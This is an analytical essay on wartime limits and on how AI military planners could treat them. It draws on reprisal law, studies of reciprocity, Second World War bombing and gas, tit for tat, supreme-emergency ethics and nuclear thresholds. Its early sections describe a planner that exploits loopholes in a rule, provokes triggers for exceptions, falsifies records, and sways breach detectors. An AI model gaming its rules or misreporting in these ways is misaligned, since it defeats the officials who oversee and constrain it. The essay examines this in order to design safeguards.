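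The planner picks the flight overhead, which is likely to make the battery switch on its radar and so permit the strike. The exception was supposed to protect crews on missions with some other purpose. The photographs are worth much less than the risk of taking them, so the flight is worthwhile only because it is likely to trigger the exception. The flight is a better choice than the road whenever the chance of a reaction is above 60 per cent, so the planner will look for routes that raise that chance.

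The plan also depends on a broad definition of "missile position". If the term means only the battery, the strike is worth 20 and the overhead flight scores 8. The flight scores 80 because the position's outline in the database also includes the depot. If the government corrects the outline, the militia's attack becomes the best plan, since the rule applied only to the government's own aircraft. A hard constraint would not have helped, because all four plans satisfy the rule as written.

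The risk also grows with the number of plans. Suppose one plan in a hundred exploits an unnoticed gap in the rule. A staff that writes three plans will probably not produce one. If the plans are independent, a program that generates 300 has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. The Air Force's recent experiment generated about that many per problem. A plan that exploits a gap also tends to rank near the top, because it gains value that the rule blocks the other plans from gaining.

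Falsifying the record destroys no extra targets, so by itself it doesn't help a planner scored on actual results. It does help if the score is based on the reports, or if a report showing no violations gives the planner more freedom the next day.

### Writing the purpose into the rule

The government could add the purpose to its rule, stating that the zone exists to keep the neighbour out of the war, that the exception exists only to protect crews on missions worth flying anyway, and that the limit also applies to allies acting at the government's request. The software can easily check whether a mission is worth flying anyway by rescoring it without the value of any strike under the exception, but with the risks left in. The distant flight then scores 3 and passes, while the overhead flight scores minus 10 and fails. The militia's attack fails because the government requested it.

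The rest needs judgement, which makes a rule less clear. A pilot with seconds to react can tell whether a radar has locked on, but not whether a strike would alarm a neighbouring government. Two officers may read the same purpose differently, and one may lose his career over it. An enemy can see a ten-mile line on a map more easily than the reason for it, which matters if the limit is part of a tacit bargain. A rule that many people negotiated may not have a single purpose. Some members of Congress, for example, supported the Cooper–Church amendment only after the clause on air support was dropped.

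Interpreting a rule by its purpose can also loosen a limit. Lavelle reasoned that the exception existed to protect his crews and that the warning tone no longer did so. But the bombing halt also had a purpose, and nobody had told him which purpose took priority. A rule for a planner would have to set that priority in advance. It could still give pilots a simple limit to follow, because pilots, unlike staffs, don't have hours to check a plan against the rule's purpose.

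## Should a limit depend on what the enemy does?

A government may adopt a limit so that the enemy will keep the same one. Such a limit is conditional, because it loses its purpose once the enemy stops keeping it. A government means to keep an unconditional limit, such as today's rule against killing prisoners, whatever the enemy does. The ban on poison gas in the Second World War was conditional. Schelling argues, in passages that Isegoria reproduces, that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed gas but that only the threat of gas in return could enforce the ban.

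Whether a limit should depend on the enemy's conduct is usually determined by the reason for the limit. If a state spares an enemy port so that the enemy will spare one of its own, an attack on its own port removes the reason for restraint. If it spares the port to keep a neighbouring power out of the war, the same attack is no reason to start bombing, since the neighbour may still join. Limits that protect civilians should depend least on the enemy's conduct, because the civilians did not commit the violation. Some limits, such as the American ban on bombing Manchuria, have several reasons and are only partly conditional.

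### Reprisals in law

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war meant to make an enemy stop its own violations. Lifting a self-imposed limit is not a reprisal, because the law already allowed the act. For example, an army might spare an enemy airfield it could lawfully bomb, then bomb it in response to an enemy attack. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful response retorsion, and the strict conditions that customary law places on reprisals do not apply to it.

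Under those conditions, a state may carry out a reprisal only after the enemy has broken the law and the state has carefully investigated the facts and tried other remedies, such as protests and warnings. The reprisal must be in proportion to the violation, though it need not take the same form, and the state must announce it publicly, since a secret reprisal cannot persuade anyone. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* adds that a government must authorise the reprisal and end it once the enemy complies. A court judgment quoted in *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* reserves the decision for the highest political or military level, not local commanders.

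The Naulilaa incident shows why inquiry comes before reprisal. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral, Portuguese troops killed three Germans at Naulilaa, a post in southern Angola, after a misunderstanding worsened by a poor interpreter. German forces then attacked Portuguese posts along the frontier. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal ruled that these attacks were not lawful reprisals, because Germany had lacked sufficient cause, had made no prior demand, and had responded out of all proportion.

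In 1863 President Lincoln ordered the execution of one Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. Treaties have since banned reprisals against most of the obvious victims. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid them against prisoners, the wounded, the shipwrecked, medical staff, and civilians in enemy hands, and a 1954 convention protects cultural property. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extended the ban to attacks on the enemy's own civilians and their property, food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams, dykes, and nuclear power stations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes reprisals against all of these as "always prohibited". Peeler, in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, notes that the 1949 negotiators also dropped the old *si omnes* clause, under which a treaty applied only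 if every state in the war had joined it.

Some governments did not fully accept the Protocol's ban on reprisals. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol forbids. It would do so only after the enemy had ignored a formal warning and the highest level of government had approved, and only until the violations stopped. Egypt, Germany and Italy reserved a more loosely worded right to react, and France made a declaration about protecting its own population. The United States never ratified the Protocol. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued in 1987 that giving up the option of reprisal would remove a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides.

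Sofaer's argument holds only if the enemy cares about the victims of the reprisals and believes that his own restraint will end them. Reprisals can harden the enemy's will to fight or start a cycle of counter-reprisals. A 1976 US Air Force manual warned commanders of both dangers and advised that threatening reprisals usually works better than carrying them out.

### Do armies answer in kind?

The best statistical evidence comes from *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), in which the American political scientist James Morrow rated how well each side in a war kept the rules towards each of its enemies, issue by issue. The ratings cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book. Of 947 ratings based on evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high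 compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent none.

The two sides tended to behave alike. In more than half of the comparisons they shared the same rating out of these four, and in over 90 per cent they were no more than one level apart. This alone does not prove that each side was responding to the other, since a brutal war may make both armies behave worse. Morrow controlled for the war's intensity, the issue and other factors, and still found reciprocity. It was stronger where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Yet he concluded that it was "not a tit-for-tat process", because the responses only loosely matched the violations that provoked them. He also could not count how often reciprocity succeeded, because when both armies obeyed the rules, he could not tell whether they did so from fear of retaliation or from conscience.

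Purely one-sided restraint seems rare. Morrow found only seven cases in which an army kept treating enemy wounded humanely even though the enemy committed frequent, serious violations. In most other cases where one side behaved much better than the other, that side had little ability to retaliate, as with North Korea against American bombing.

Compliance also varied with who could break the rule. It was best on chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless their commanders issue them. It was worst on the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can kill, and second worst on the treatment of prisoners. Morrow attributes this pattern to noise, meaning violations that a government did not order but its enemy may mistake for policy. Armies responded to violations by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to official ones. Such a response may push a government to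 discipline its troops, but may also punish one that was trying to comply.

Schelling observed that states tend to respond to an offence in kind, for example by answering a restriction on diplomats with another restriction on diplomats. Morrow checked whether armies that suffer violations on one issue retaliate on another, and found little sign of it. He calls this separation between issues a firewall, though he admits that the evidence for it is weak. If it is real, an army can stop observing one limit and still keep the others.

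Reciprocity explains some large differences in conduct less well than it seems to. According to Chilton, about 4 per cent of the Western prisoners in German camps died in the Second World War, while 57 per cent of the Soviet prisoners died, more than three million men. Morrow attributes this difference to the treaty on prisoners, which Germany and the Western powers had ratified and the Soviet Union had not. But the Nazi government also saw the eastern war as a racial one and planned for mass starvation there, and it is hard to believe that Soviet ratification would have saved most of those men.

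### Why gas stayed out of the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets and the use of poison gas. Britain and Germany entered the Second World War wanting to observe limits on all three. The submarine limit collapsed soon after the fighting began and the bombing limit later, but neither side used gas against the other. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why accidents helped destroy some of these limits and not others.

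He argues that this depended on how each armed service already liked to fight. When the enemy broke a limit by accident, officers whose service favored the forbidden method treated the accident as a provocation and stressed the advantages of escalating. Officers whose service did not favor it accepted that the enemy had made a mistake, played down the evidence and tried to reassure the other side. The Royal Air Force had long believed in strategic bombing and the German navy in attacking merchant shipping, while most senior soldiers considered gas a nuisance that slowed an advance.

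A later accident shows how easily gas might have come into the war. On 2 December 1943 German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. Hundreds of servicemen and sailors developed gas burns, and dozens died. Doctors who did not know about the cargo had good reason to suspect a German gas attack. Investigators traced the gas to the American bombs, and the Allies kept the matter quiet. If a program had been instructed to retaliate when gas injuries followed an enemy air raid, the events at Bari would have met that condition.

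Simpler theories than Legro's could also explain the restraint on gas in the Second World War. Both sides feared gas attacks on their own cities, central control made accidental use unlikely, and "no gas" was an easy limit to recognise. But those advantages did not prevent gas use in the First World War. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain did the same that September, and gas became routine. Reciprocity can sustain a ban, but it can just as easily make violations normal once one side breaks it.

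### The bombing of 1940

Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities when the Second World War began. Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, traces how that restraint ended. He thinks Britain crossed its last clear barrier to escalation with a Cabinet decision in May 1940, when German armies were overrunning France and German bombers had just destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. Until then, Britain had confined its bombers to narrowly defined military targets. The Cabinet now let them attack targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments. Ministers apparently believed they could stop whenever they chose.

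On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed central London by mistake, against Hitler's orders. Britain bombed Berlin the next night and returned several times. On 7 September the Germans began their mass attack on London, which Hitler presented as a reprisal.

Sallagar thinks Germany would have attacked London even without the navigational error that appears to have set off the spiral. Hitler had threatened an invasion that he doubted would succeed, and destroying London offered him a way out. The British raids gave him an excuse. Sallagar's judgement about what would have happened without them is hard to test, but the May decision supports part of it, since Britain had loosened its own limit three months before the error.

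He also criticises the British for assuming that Hitler shared their idea of a measured exchange, one raid for another. Hitler called whatever he wanted to do a reprisal and made it many times larger than the offence. Britain itself escalated less out of revenge than because its crews could not find small targets at night and so bombed larger ones. When the Cabinet formally made German civilian morale the main aim in 1942, it was largely approving what the bombers were already doing.

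### Tit for tat and mistakes

The exchange that British leaders expected resembles a strategy from game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They usually score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores nothing. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can punish a defection in later rounds.

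Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, invited specialists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated games, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, although the other entrants knew it had won the first.

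Tit for tat works badly when either side makes mistakes. Suppose both sides follow it, and A wrongly believes that B has broken a limit. A retaliates the next week while B keeps to the limit. The week after, B retaliates, while A returns to restraint because B kept to the limit the week before. They keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake changes the pattern. In the long run, even a small rate of random error leaves each side cooperating only half the time, with an average score of 2.25 instead of the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

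Several variants deal with this by forgiving. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in the second, where some programs exploited it. Generous tit for tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1992, forgives some defections at random. With the scores above, it can forgive one in three without inviting exploitation, and a single mistake then leads to an average of two further retaliations instead of an endless series. Contrite tit for tat accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. It needs both sides to agree on who made the mistake, so it fails when A believes that B started it.

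The game differs from war in at least two ways. Every defection in it is the same size, whereas Hitler answered a few raids with months of bombing. The players can also always try again next round, but returning to cooperation doesn't restore a destroyed city.

### How often would a trigger misfire?

A conditional limit in an AI planner could use an automatic trigger that lifts the limit as soon as software detects a violation. Suppose the enemy is complying, but the detector has a 2 per cent chance each week of wrongly reporting a breach. The chance of at least one false retaliation in 26 weeks is then 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41 per cent. If both sides use such triggers, the chance that at least one is set off by a false report rises to 65 per cent.

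Requiring a second detector to confirm the first greatly reduces the risk of false retaliation if their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by the first makes a mistake by the second no more likely. Both are then wrong in the same week with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, and the chance of a false retaliation over 26 weeks falls to about 1 per cent. Two sensors that share a satellite link, a map or an analyst do not have independent errors.

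| Chance that the second source repeats the first one's error | Chance of a false retaliation in 26 weeks |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 41% |

The Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964 shows how separate reports can share the same error. North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer on 2 August. Two nights later American ships reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Washington had radar contacts, sonar reports and intercepted messages, but nervous crews had misread the radar and sonar, and officials mistook messages about the earlier fight for evidence of a new one. The crews and the officials were all expecting an attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes that night. Schelling, writing before the error was widely known, reported that 32 of the 33 members of two Senate committees approved of the response. People made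 these decisions, so having a person in the chain does not make the evidence independent if that person reads the same reports with the same expectations.

Requiring confirmation also means missing more real violations. If each detector catches 90 per cent of them, and their failures are independent too, both will catch only 81 per cent. Waiting also gives the violator time. Suppose the second check takes three days and each day of unanswered attacks does 10 points of harm. With one real violation in the half-year, waiting adds 30 points of harm and reduces the chance of a false retaliation by about 40 percentage points. The delay is worth it if a false retaliation would do more than about 75 points of harm. A mistaken attack on another country's cities plainly would, though a mistaken drone flight might not. The Air Force manual of 1976 advised that reprisals should be quick to be effective.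 The enemy may also mistake a late response for a fresh attack.

### What software could decide

A planner should keep limits that protect prisoners, the wounded or civilians whatever it detects, with no trigger for lifting them. The law makes most of these limits unconditional, and even Britain's reservation requires a warning and a government decision before any reprisal. If ministers ever claimed a right of reprisal, they would have to examine the facts of that case, which they could not do by approving a trigger months earlier.

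Sanctuaries and bans on whole classes of weapon are political limits, so a government could legally make many of them conditional. But people should still decide when to lift them, because that decision often depends on evidence about intentions. In October 1950, American jets strafed a Soviet airfield by mistake. A detector in Moscow would have correctly reported an attack on Soviet territory, but Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether it meant a new American policy.

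The strongest argument for automation is deterrence. Leaders may hesitate to carry out a threat, and an enemy who expects hesitation may test them. An automatic response removes that doubt, provided the enemy knows about it and believes it. But it also removes the chance to notice that the violation was an accident. Based on the figures above, false alarms would also be common unless the confirmations were independent.

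Triggers are better suited to small, reversible responses. For example, two armies might each keep surveillance drones out of a strip along a ceasefire line. If several independent sensors detected an enemy drone there, software could send one unarmed drone in reply and restore the limit the next day unless an officer decided otherwise. Restoring the limit automatically would work like the forgiveness in generous tit for tat. For larger limits, software could alert officials and prepare options while the limit stayed in force.

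The detector would also have to be separate from the planner. In the earlier example of the supply depots, the best plan scored 100 if the sanctuary could be attacked and 70 if it could not, so a finding that the enemy had broken the bargain would raise the planner's score by 30 points. If the planner could influence that finding, it would tend to interpret doubtful evidence as a breach, or to plan flights likely to provoke one, much as the planner in the missile-battery example sought out the exception. The planner's score should not depend on what the detector reports.

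Letting software restore a limit is safer than letting it lift one. If software wrongly concludes that the enemy has stopped and halts the bombing, the state may lose some military advantage until someone corrects the mistake. An enemy could exploit this by pausing whenever it needed to repair a bridge, so officers would need the power to overrule the halt.

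## When may a state abandon its limits?

A government may also want to drop a limit because it is losing, even though the enemy has kept every bargain. Leaders can drop a self-imposed limit on their own judgement. They cannot waive the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, but some philosophers argue that they should break it in extreme danger. Their argument also matters for lesser limits because it is a careful attempt to define an emergency.

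### Walzer's argument

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer called such a danger a supreme emergency in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), borrowing the phrase from Winston Churchill. Walzer holds that civilians have a right to immunity from attack, which no ordinary military advantage outweighs. A government may override that right only if the danger is imminent, so close that no other way of fighting remains. The danger must also be of an "unusual and horrifying kind", such as the massacre or enslavement of a people, so most defeats would not qualify.

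Walzer thinks Churchill invoked "supreme emergency" too early. As the minister in charge of the navy in the first months of the war, Churchill wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop shipments of iron ore to Germany. He told the Cabinet that in a supreme emergency the letter of the law must not obstruct those defending it. Walzer agrees that a Nazi victory would have been a catastrophe, but he thinks Britain was looking for a quick success and was not yet close to defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

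Walzer thinks Britain's danger passed both tests after France fell that summer. German armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only British force that could strike Germany itself. Its crews flew at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of them, so an air offensive meant bombing cities. Walzer describes the decision to bomb them as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. He says a leader who had looked hard for alternatives and found none would have to make that wager.

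Walzer thinks the emergency that excused Britain's bombing of German cities had ended by the summer of 1942, when the Soviet and American war efforts had given Britain other ways to win. Churchill acknowledged that July that Britain had other options, but he continued the bombing. It killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and by Walzer's account most of those civilians died after the emergency had ended.

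Walzer argues that leaders who act in a supreme emergency still do wrong. The victims keep their rights even while a government overrides them, so those who give the orders are "murderers, though in a good cause". He does not want courts to punish them, but he thinks they must bear the guilt openly. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, but his government withheld a peerage from Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and Walzer saw this as a small step towards restoring the rule.

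John Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, defends a similar exemption for "extreme crisis". He argues that Germany could not be allowed to win because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism. He thinks a democracy facing a milder enemy might do better to accept defeat on reasonable terms. In his view, Britain's exemption ended sometime between the failure of Germany's first assault on the Soviet Union in 1941 and the battle of Stalingrad. He holds that the United States never had an exemption against Japan, so he condemns both the firebombing of Japanese cities and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima.

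Rawls thinks leaders must decide by judging whether certain objective circumstances exist, not by balancing interests. He also thinks they must work out their principles well in advance, because principles first raised late in a war easily become "so many more considerations to be balanced in the scales".

### The objections

If civilian immunity is a fundamental right, it is hard to see how danger to others could suspend it. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, argues that Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies makes an inalienable right conditional and brings back the utilitarian weighing of lives that Walzer rejects elsewhere. Medina (2024) finds a similar conflict between Rawls's exemption and his Kantian theory of justice. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exception as tightly limited and consistent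 with his belief that morality rests on more than one foundation. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, sees no need for a special doctrine, because the ordinary rules for justifying a violation of rights already cover such cases.

Bellamy's own position is less strict than it sounds. He would let a state in extreme danger risk more civilian deaths as a foreseen side effect of attacks on military targets, as long as it did not aim at civilians. A desperate government could still kill a great many people without breaking that rule.

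Walzer also gives states a permission that he denies to individuals, who may not kill innocent people to save themselves. Toner, in *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, argues that this permission cannot be limited to states, and he hopes that many readers will reject the exemption for that reason. The number of lives saved doesn't justify treating states differently. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, imagines a small, decent community that can escape extermination only by using weapons of mass destruction. As people usually understand the exemption, the community may use them even if it kills more innocent people than it saves.

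Walzer had himself rejected the arithmetic because it would give large nations more rights than small ones, and he admitted he was not sure he could explain the difference. *'Supreme Emergencies', ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* (Reiner, 2015) defends him by arguing that he values political communities only for what they mean to their members. That answers the charge that Walzer puts communities above people, but it does not show why a community needs a state. A stateless people facing extermination has at least as good a claim to the exception as a state does. A consistent exception would therefore be open to many more groups, including armed movements whose claims outsiders would struggle to check.

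Leaders at war can nearly always persuade themselves that their situation is desperate. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, excused the invasion of neutral Belgium by telling his parliament that "necessity knows no law", though Germany's survival was not at stake. Bellamy points out that Serbs in the 1990s could have claimed a supreme emergency because they feared massacre and expulsion if they lost, though he finds the claim implausible. Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the idea should be equally available to one's enemies. Walzer can reply that people abuse every excuse, including self-defence, and that his tests at least give outsiders grounds to reject a false claim, though the rejection may come too late to save the victims.

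The excuse also requires the bombing to have been useful, since an emergency cannot excuse a crime that does nothing to end it. Bellamy calls the bombing ineffective because German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the comparison mostly covers the period after Walzer's excuse had lapsed, and production might have grown faster still without the bombing. The 1941 study is stronger evidence because it describes what the bombers could do during the emergency. Walzer knew the facts were doubtful and called his version of the choice a "morally important fantasy", in which only the bombing of cities could much improve the odds. Such a hypothetical is legitimate in philosophy, but it leaves the exception without a clear historical example.

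Bellamy is better on why the choice looked so stark. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, had long promoted attacks on the enemy's population, so the service had little else to offer ministers when the emergency came. John Slessor, another RAF officer, had argued in the early 1930s for attacking an enemy army's supply lines and headquarters instead. His method was not a full substitute in 1940, because Britain no longer had an army on the Continent for the bombers to support. Even so, ministers' options in the crisis depended heavily on what their staffs had prepared years earlier.

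### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. All 14 judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with the law of war, and by 11 votes to three they found that no comprehensive ban existed. The central conclusion was that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that the Court could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and it passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui.

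The seven judges who voted against this conclusion had opposite reasons.

| Judge | Reason for voting against |
|---|---|
| Weeramantry, Koroma | Nuclear weapons are unlawful in every circumstance |
| Shahabuddeen | The Court could and should have given a definite answer, one way or the other |
| Guillaume, Schwebel | The law permits their use or threat in some extreme cases |
| Higgins | The refusal to decide was unnecessary and wrong in law |
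| Oda | The Court should not have answered the request at all |

*International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a fact sheet by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, adds the first three judges in the table to the majority and counts ten votes to four for general illegality. That is a reasonable reading of the general rule, but the majority disagreed about the exception. Judge Fleischhauer would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state whose existence was threatened. Judge Ranjeva thought the Court had upheld no such exception, and Judge Bedjaoui denied that it had left the possibility open. Judge Guillaume, by contrast, concluded that states are free to act as they think fit where the law gives no guidance.

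Koroma objected that the opinion left the states most likely to use nuclear weapons to judge whether they were allowed to. The phrase about a state's survival also sets a lower standard than Walzer's, because a state can disappear without a massacre, as East Germany did in 1990.

### Where would the threshold lie?

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Threshold deontology adds that consequences can justify breaking a prohibition once the harm of keeping it reaches some level. If that level were 1,000 lives, killing an innocent person to save 999 people would be wrong, but killing one to save 1,000 could be justified.

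The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. Michael Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes Alexander's worry that thresholds look like alien additions, made in desperation to escape counterexamples. Cook, in a thesis defending threshold deontology, replies that a society could set them democratically by appealing to common moral intuitions. A voting age of 18 is not much better than 17 or 19, but a country has to choose one, and people accept the choice. This reply deals with the exact number better than with the deeper complaint that the theory never explains why consequences should start to override the prohibition at any point. Intuitions also change under bombardment, so a society would do better to consult them in peacetime.

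The size of the violation creates a further problem. If the level is a fixed number, such as a million people in danger, then once the danger reaches it, the prohibition no longer blocks a plan that kills 900,000 others to save them. Suppose instead that the level is a ratio, so that a plan must save at least 1,000 people for each innocent person it kills. If *L* is the number saved and *K* the number killed, the plan is acceptable whenever *L* − 1,000*K* is zero or more. For a planner, this rule is the same as a large penalty for each innocent death. Rawls's version avoids both results because it depends on whether particular circumstances exist, but somebody has to judge whether they do.

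### Building an exception into a planner

If an enemy were overrunning the country, an AI planner with no emergency exception would still reject every plan that crossed a limit. The government would probably switch it off and plan by hand, losing the software's other checks, including those that keep hospitals off the target list.

An exception avoids this, but the outcome then depends on who can declare an emergency. Suppose there are 1,000 crises, and only one is a true supreme emergency. A planner that can invoke the exception itself recognises a true emergency 95 per cent of the time and wrongly declares one in 2 per cent of the other crises. If the planner instead needs a named official's approval, the official approves 90 per cent of its correct requests and 10 per cent of its mistaken ones.

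| Who can invoke the exception | True emergencies acted on, on average | False emergencies declared, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The planner | 0.95 | 20 |
| A named official, at the planner's request | 0.86 | 2 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |

About 95 per cent of the planner's own declarations would be false because true emergencies are so rare. The official would prevent 18 false declarations while missing about 0.1 more true emergencies than the planner. Leaving the decision to the planner would be better only if missing a true emergency did about 190 times as much harm as a false declaration.

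Letting the official declare an emergency is better than allowing no exception if missing a true emergency does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false declaration. If lifting the limit would avert disaster only half the time, that threshold doubles. An exception to a sanctuary would usually still be justified, since bombing some depots needlessly is much less serious than losing the country. It might not be justified for a ban on nuclear weapons, because a false declaration could cause the destruction that the exception was meant to prevent.

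The calculation is generous to the official, who in practice would be reading the planner's own forecasts. Walzer's requirement that no other means remain is especially easy to distort. A planner that has worked mostly on plans beyond the limit will find few good ones within it, leaving the official with the same narrow choice that the RAF gave ministers in 1940. A separate staff, with its own software, should therefore look for the best plan within the limit and report directly to the official. It should also check how the planner's instructions describe the crisis, since mentioning national survival or a deadline may change how an AI model behaves.

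The rule against attacking civilians should have no exception in the software. The law provides none, and Walzer would excuse the act only in leaders who bear the guilt for it. A program cannot bear guilt. A government that accepted his argument would have to plan the attack without the program, and the extra work would give its officers time to object. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the Court left part of the law unsettled. Given the harm a false declaration could do, it seems safer for the planner never to propose using them and for leaders to consider them separately. A named official should be able to invoke an exception to sanctuaries and similar political limits.

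The official should lift one limit at a time, so that the others stay in force, and each permission should expire unless the official renews it. Britain kept bombing cities for almost three years after Walzer's excuse for it no longer applied. If the permission had expired every month, ministers could have renewed it in August 1942 only by declaring that Britain still had no other way to fight, weeks after Churchill had acknowledged that it had one.

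## Are there real thresholds in war, or only rising costs?

Keeping nuclear weapons out of a planner's ordinary options assumes that these weapons differ in kind from others, and strategists have disagreed about this since the 1950s. Some believe that war has thresholds, and that crossing one changes what both sides expect next even if the act itself does little damage. Others see violence as a continuous scale and think a government should compare its options by what each would achieve, what it would destroy and how the enemy would probably respond.

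### The smallest nuclear weapon

The Davy Crockett, a small launcher that the US Army deployed from 1961 to 1971, is a good test of the two views. It fired the W54, which weighed about 23 kilograms and was the smallest nuclear warhead the United States fielded. Estimates of this version's yield range from 10 to 20 tons of TNT, and two test explosions in Nevada in July 1962 yielded about 18 and 22 tons. The GBU-43/B, a conventional bomb that the United States dropped on Afghanistan in 2017, has a similar yield of about 11 tons, and Russia claimed 44 tons for a conventional bomb it tested in 2007. Conventional bombs were less powerful when the Davy Crockett was in service. The largest that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam held only about six tons of explosive.

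An air raid could do more damage than a Davy Crockett round. The 630 tons of bombs dropped on Sinuiju in November 1950 had the explosive power of more than 15 Davy Crockett rounds, even if only half the bombs' weight was explosive.

The W54 did differ physically from a large conventional bomb, because its radiation could kill people about 400 metres away, well beyond the usual lethal range of its blast. A model that counted only blast would score the two weapons almost alike, and one that also counted radiation would show a moderate difference. Neither model would show the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as the largest in war, as a theory of thresholds does.

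### The case for treating them as firepower

President Eisenhower's administration tried to make nuclear weapons ordinary. In 1953 Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on using them would somehow have to be destroyed. That October, the administration declared them "as available for use as other munitions" in its basic security policy. In 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

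The case against a strict distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was serious. A soldier burned by napalm suffers no less than one burned by a nuclear fireball, and an army that gives up its most effective weapon may lose more of its own men. In Europe, the distinction also favoured the Soviet Union, which had more troops. Brodie, one of the early theorists of limited war, argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1966) that using a few small nuclear weapons might make an aggressor more cautious instead of leading to all-out war.

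Greater accuracy has since strengthened the argument from damage. The B61-12, a recent American nuclear bomb, has a minimum yield equivalent to about 300 tons of TNT. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people if it used existing high-yield missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 if it used accurate low-yield weapons.

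Analysts who see only rising costs in war, rather than real thresholds, can still find many reasons for restraint. In *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, Costlow (2023) lists several that would apply even against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Using a nuclear weapon might bring other states into the war, alienate allies, encourage hostile states to build their own, or look like weakness. He includes moral objections but doubts that they would matter much in Russia or China. He also argues that fear of further damage could keep restraining leaders after a limited nuclear war had begun.

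### The case for a firebreak

Schelling accepted in 1960 that the development of small nuclear weapons had removed most of the technical basis for treating nuclear weapons as a separate class. But he argued that people who called them "just another weapon" were analysing what weapons do, when the question was how enemies find limits. For example, the United States had sent equipment to the war in Indochina but no troops. An economist could argue that equipment and manpower are interchangeable, yet governments treated sending troops as a much larger step. In his account, nuclear weapons are different because there is a powerful tradition of treating them as different.

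The first use of a nuclear weapon would therefore do harm beyond its immediate damage, because neither side could rely on the tradition of not using nuclear weapons in the next war. The two sides would also be fighting over the rules for using them. If the United States used one to defend Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, Moscow or Beijing might answer with another to avoid accepting an inferior role, even if this did nothing to help capture the island. Costlow is right that leaders would still be afraid after the first use. Their fear would make them want to stop, but they still wouldn't know where the other side would stop.

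Officials in the Kennedy administration used this to argue for larger conventional forces. Kennedy said in December 1962 that whoever resorts to nuclear weapons "moves into a whole new world". In 1963 Alain Enthoven, an economist at the Defense Department, argued that a recognised firebreak separated conventional from nuclear war, and that no comparable one separated small nuclear weapons from large ones. In forestry, a firebreak is a strip cleared to stop a fire from spreading. On this argument, NATO needed enough conventional troops to avoid having to cross the firebreak early.

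The political scientist Nina Tannenwald adds a moral explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or why Britain used none against Argentina in the Falklands. In her view, people had come to find the weapons abhorrent, and leaders either felt the same way or feared the reaction of people who did. During the Korean War, an American official observed that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing but would affect world opinion very differently.

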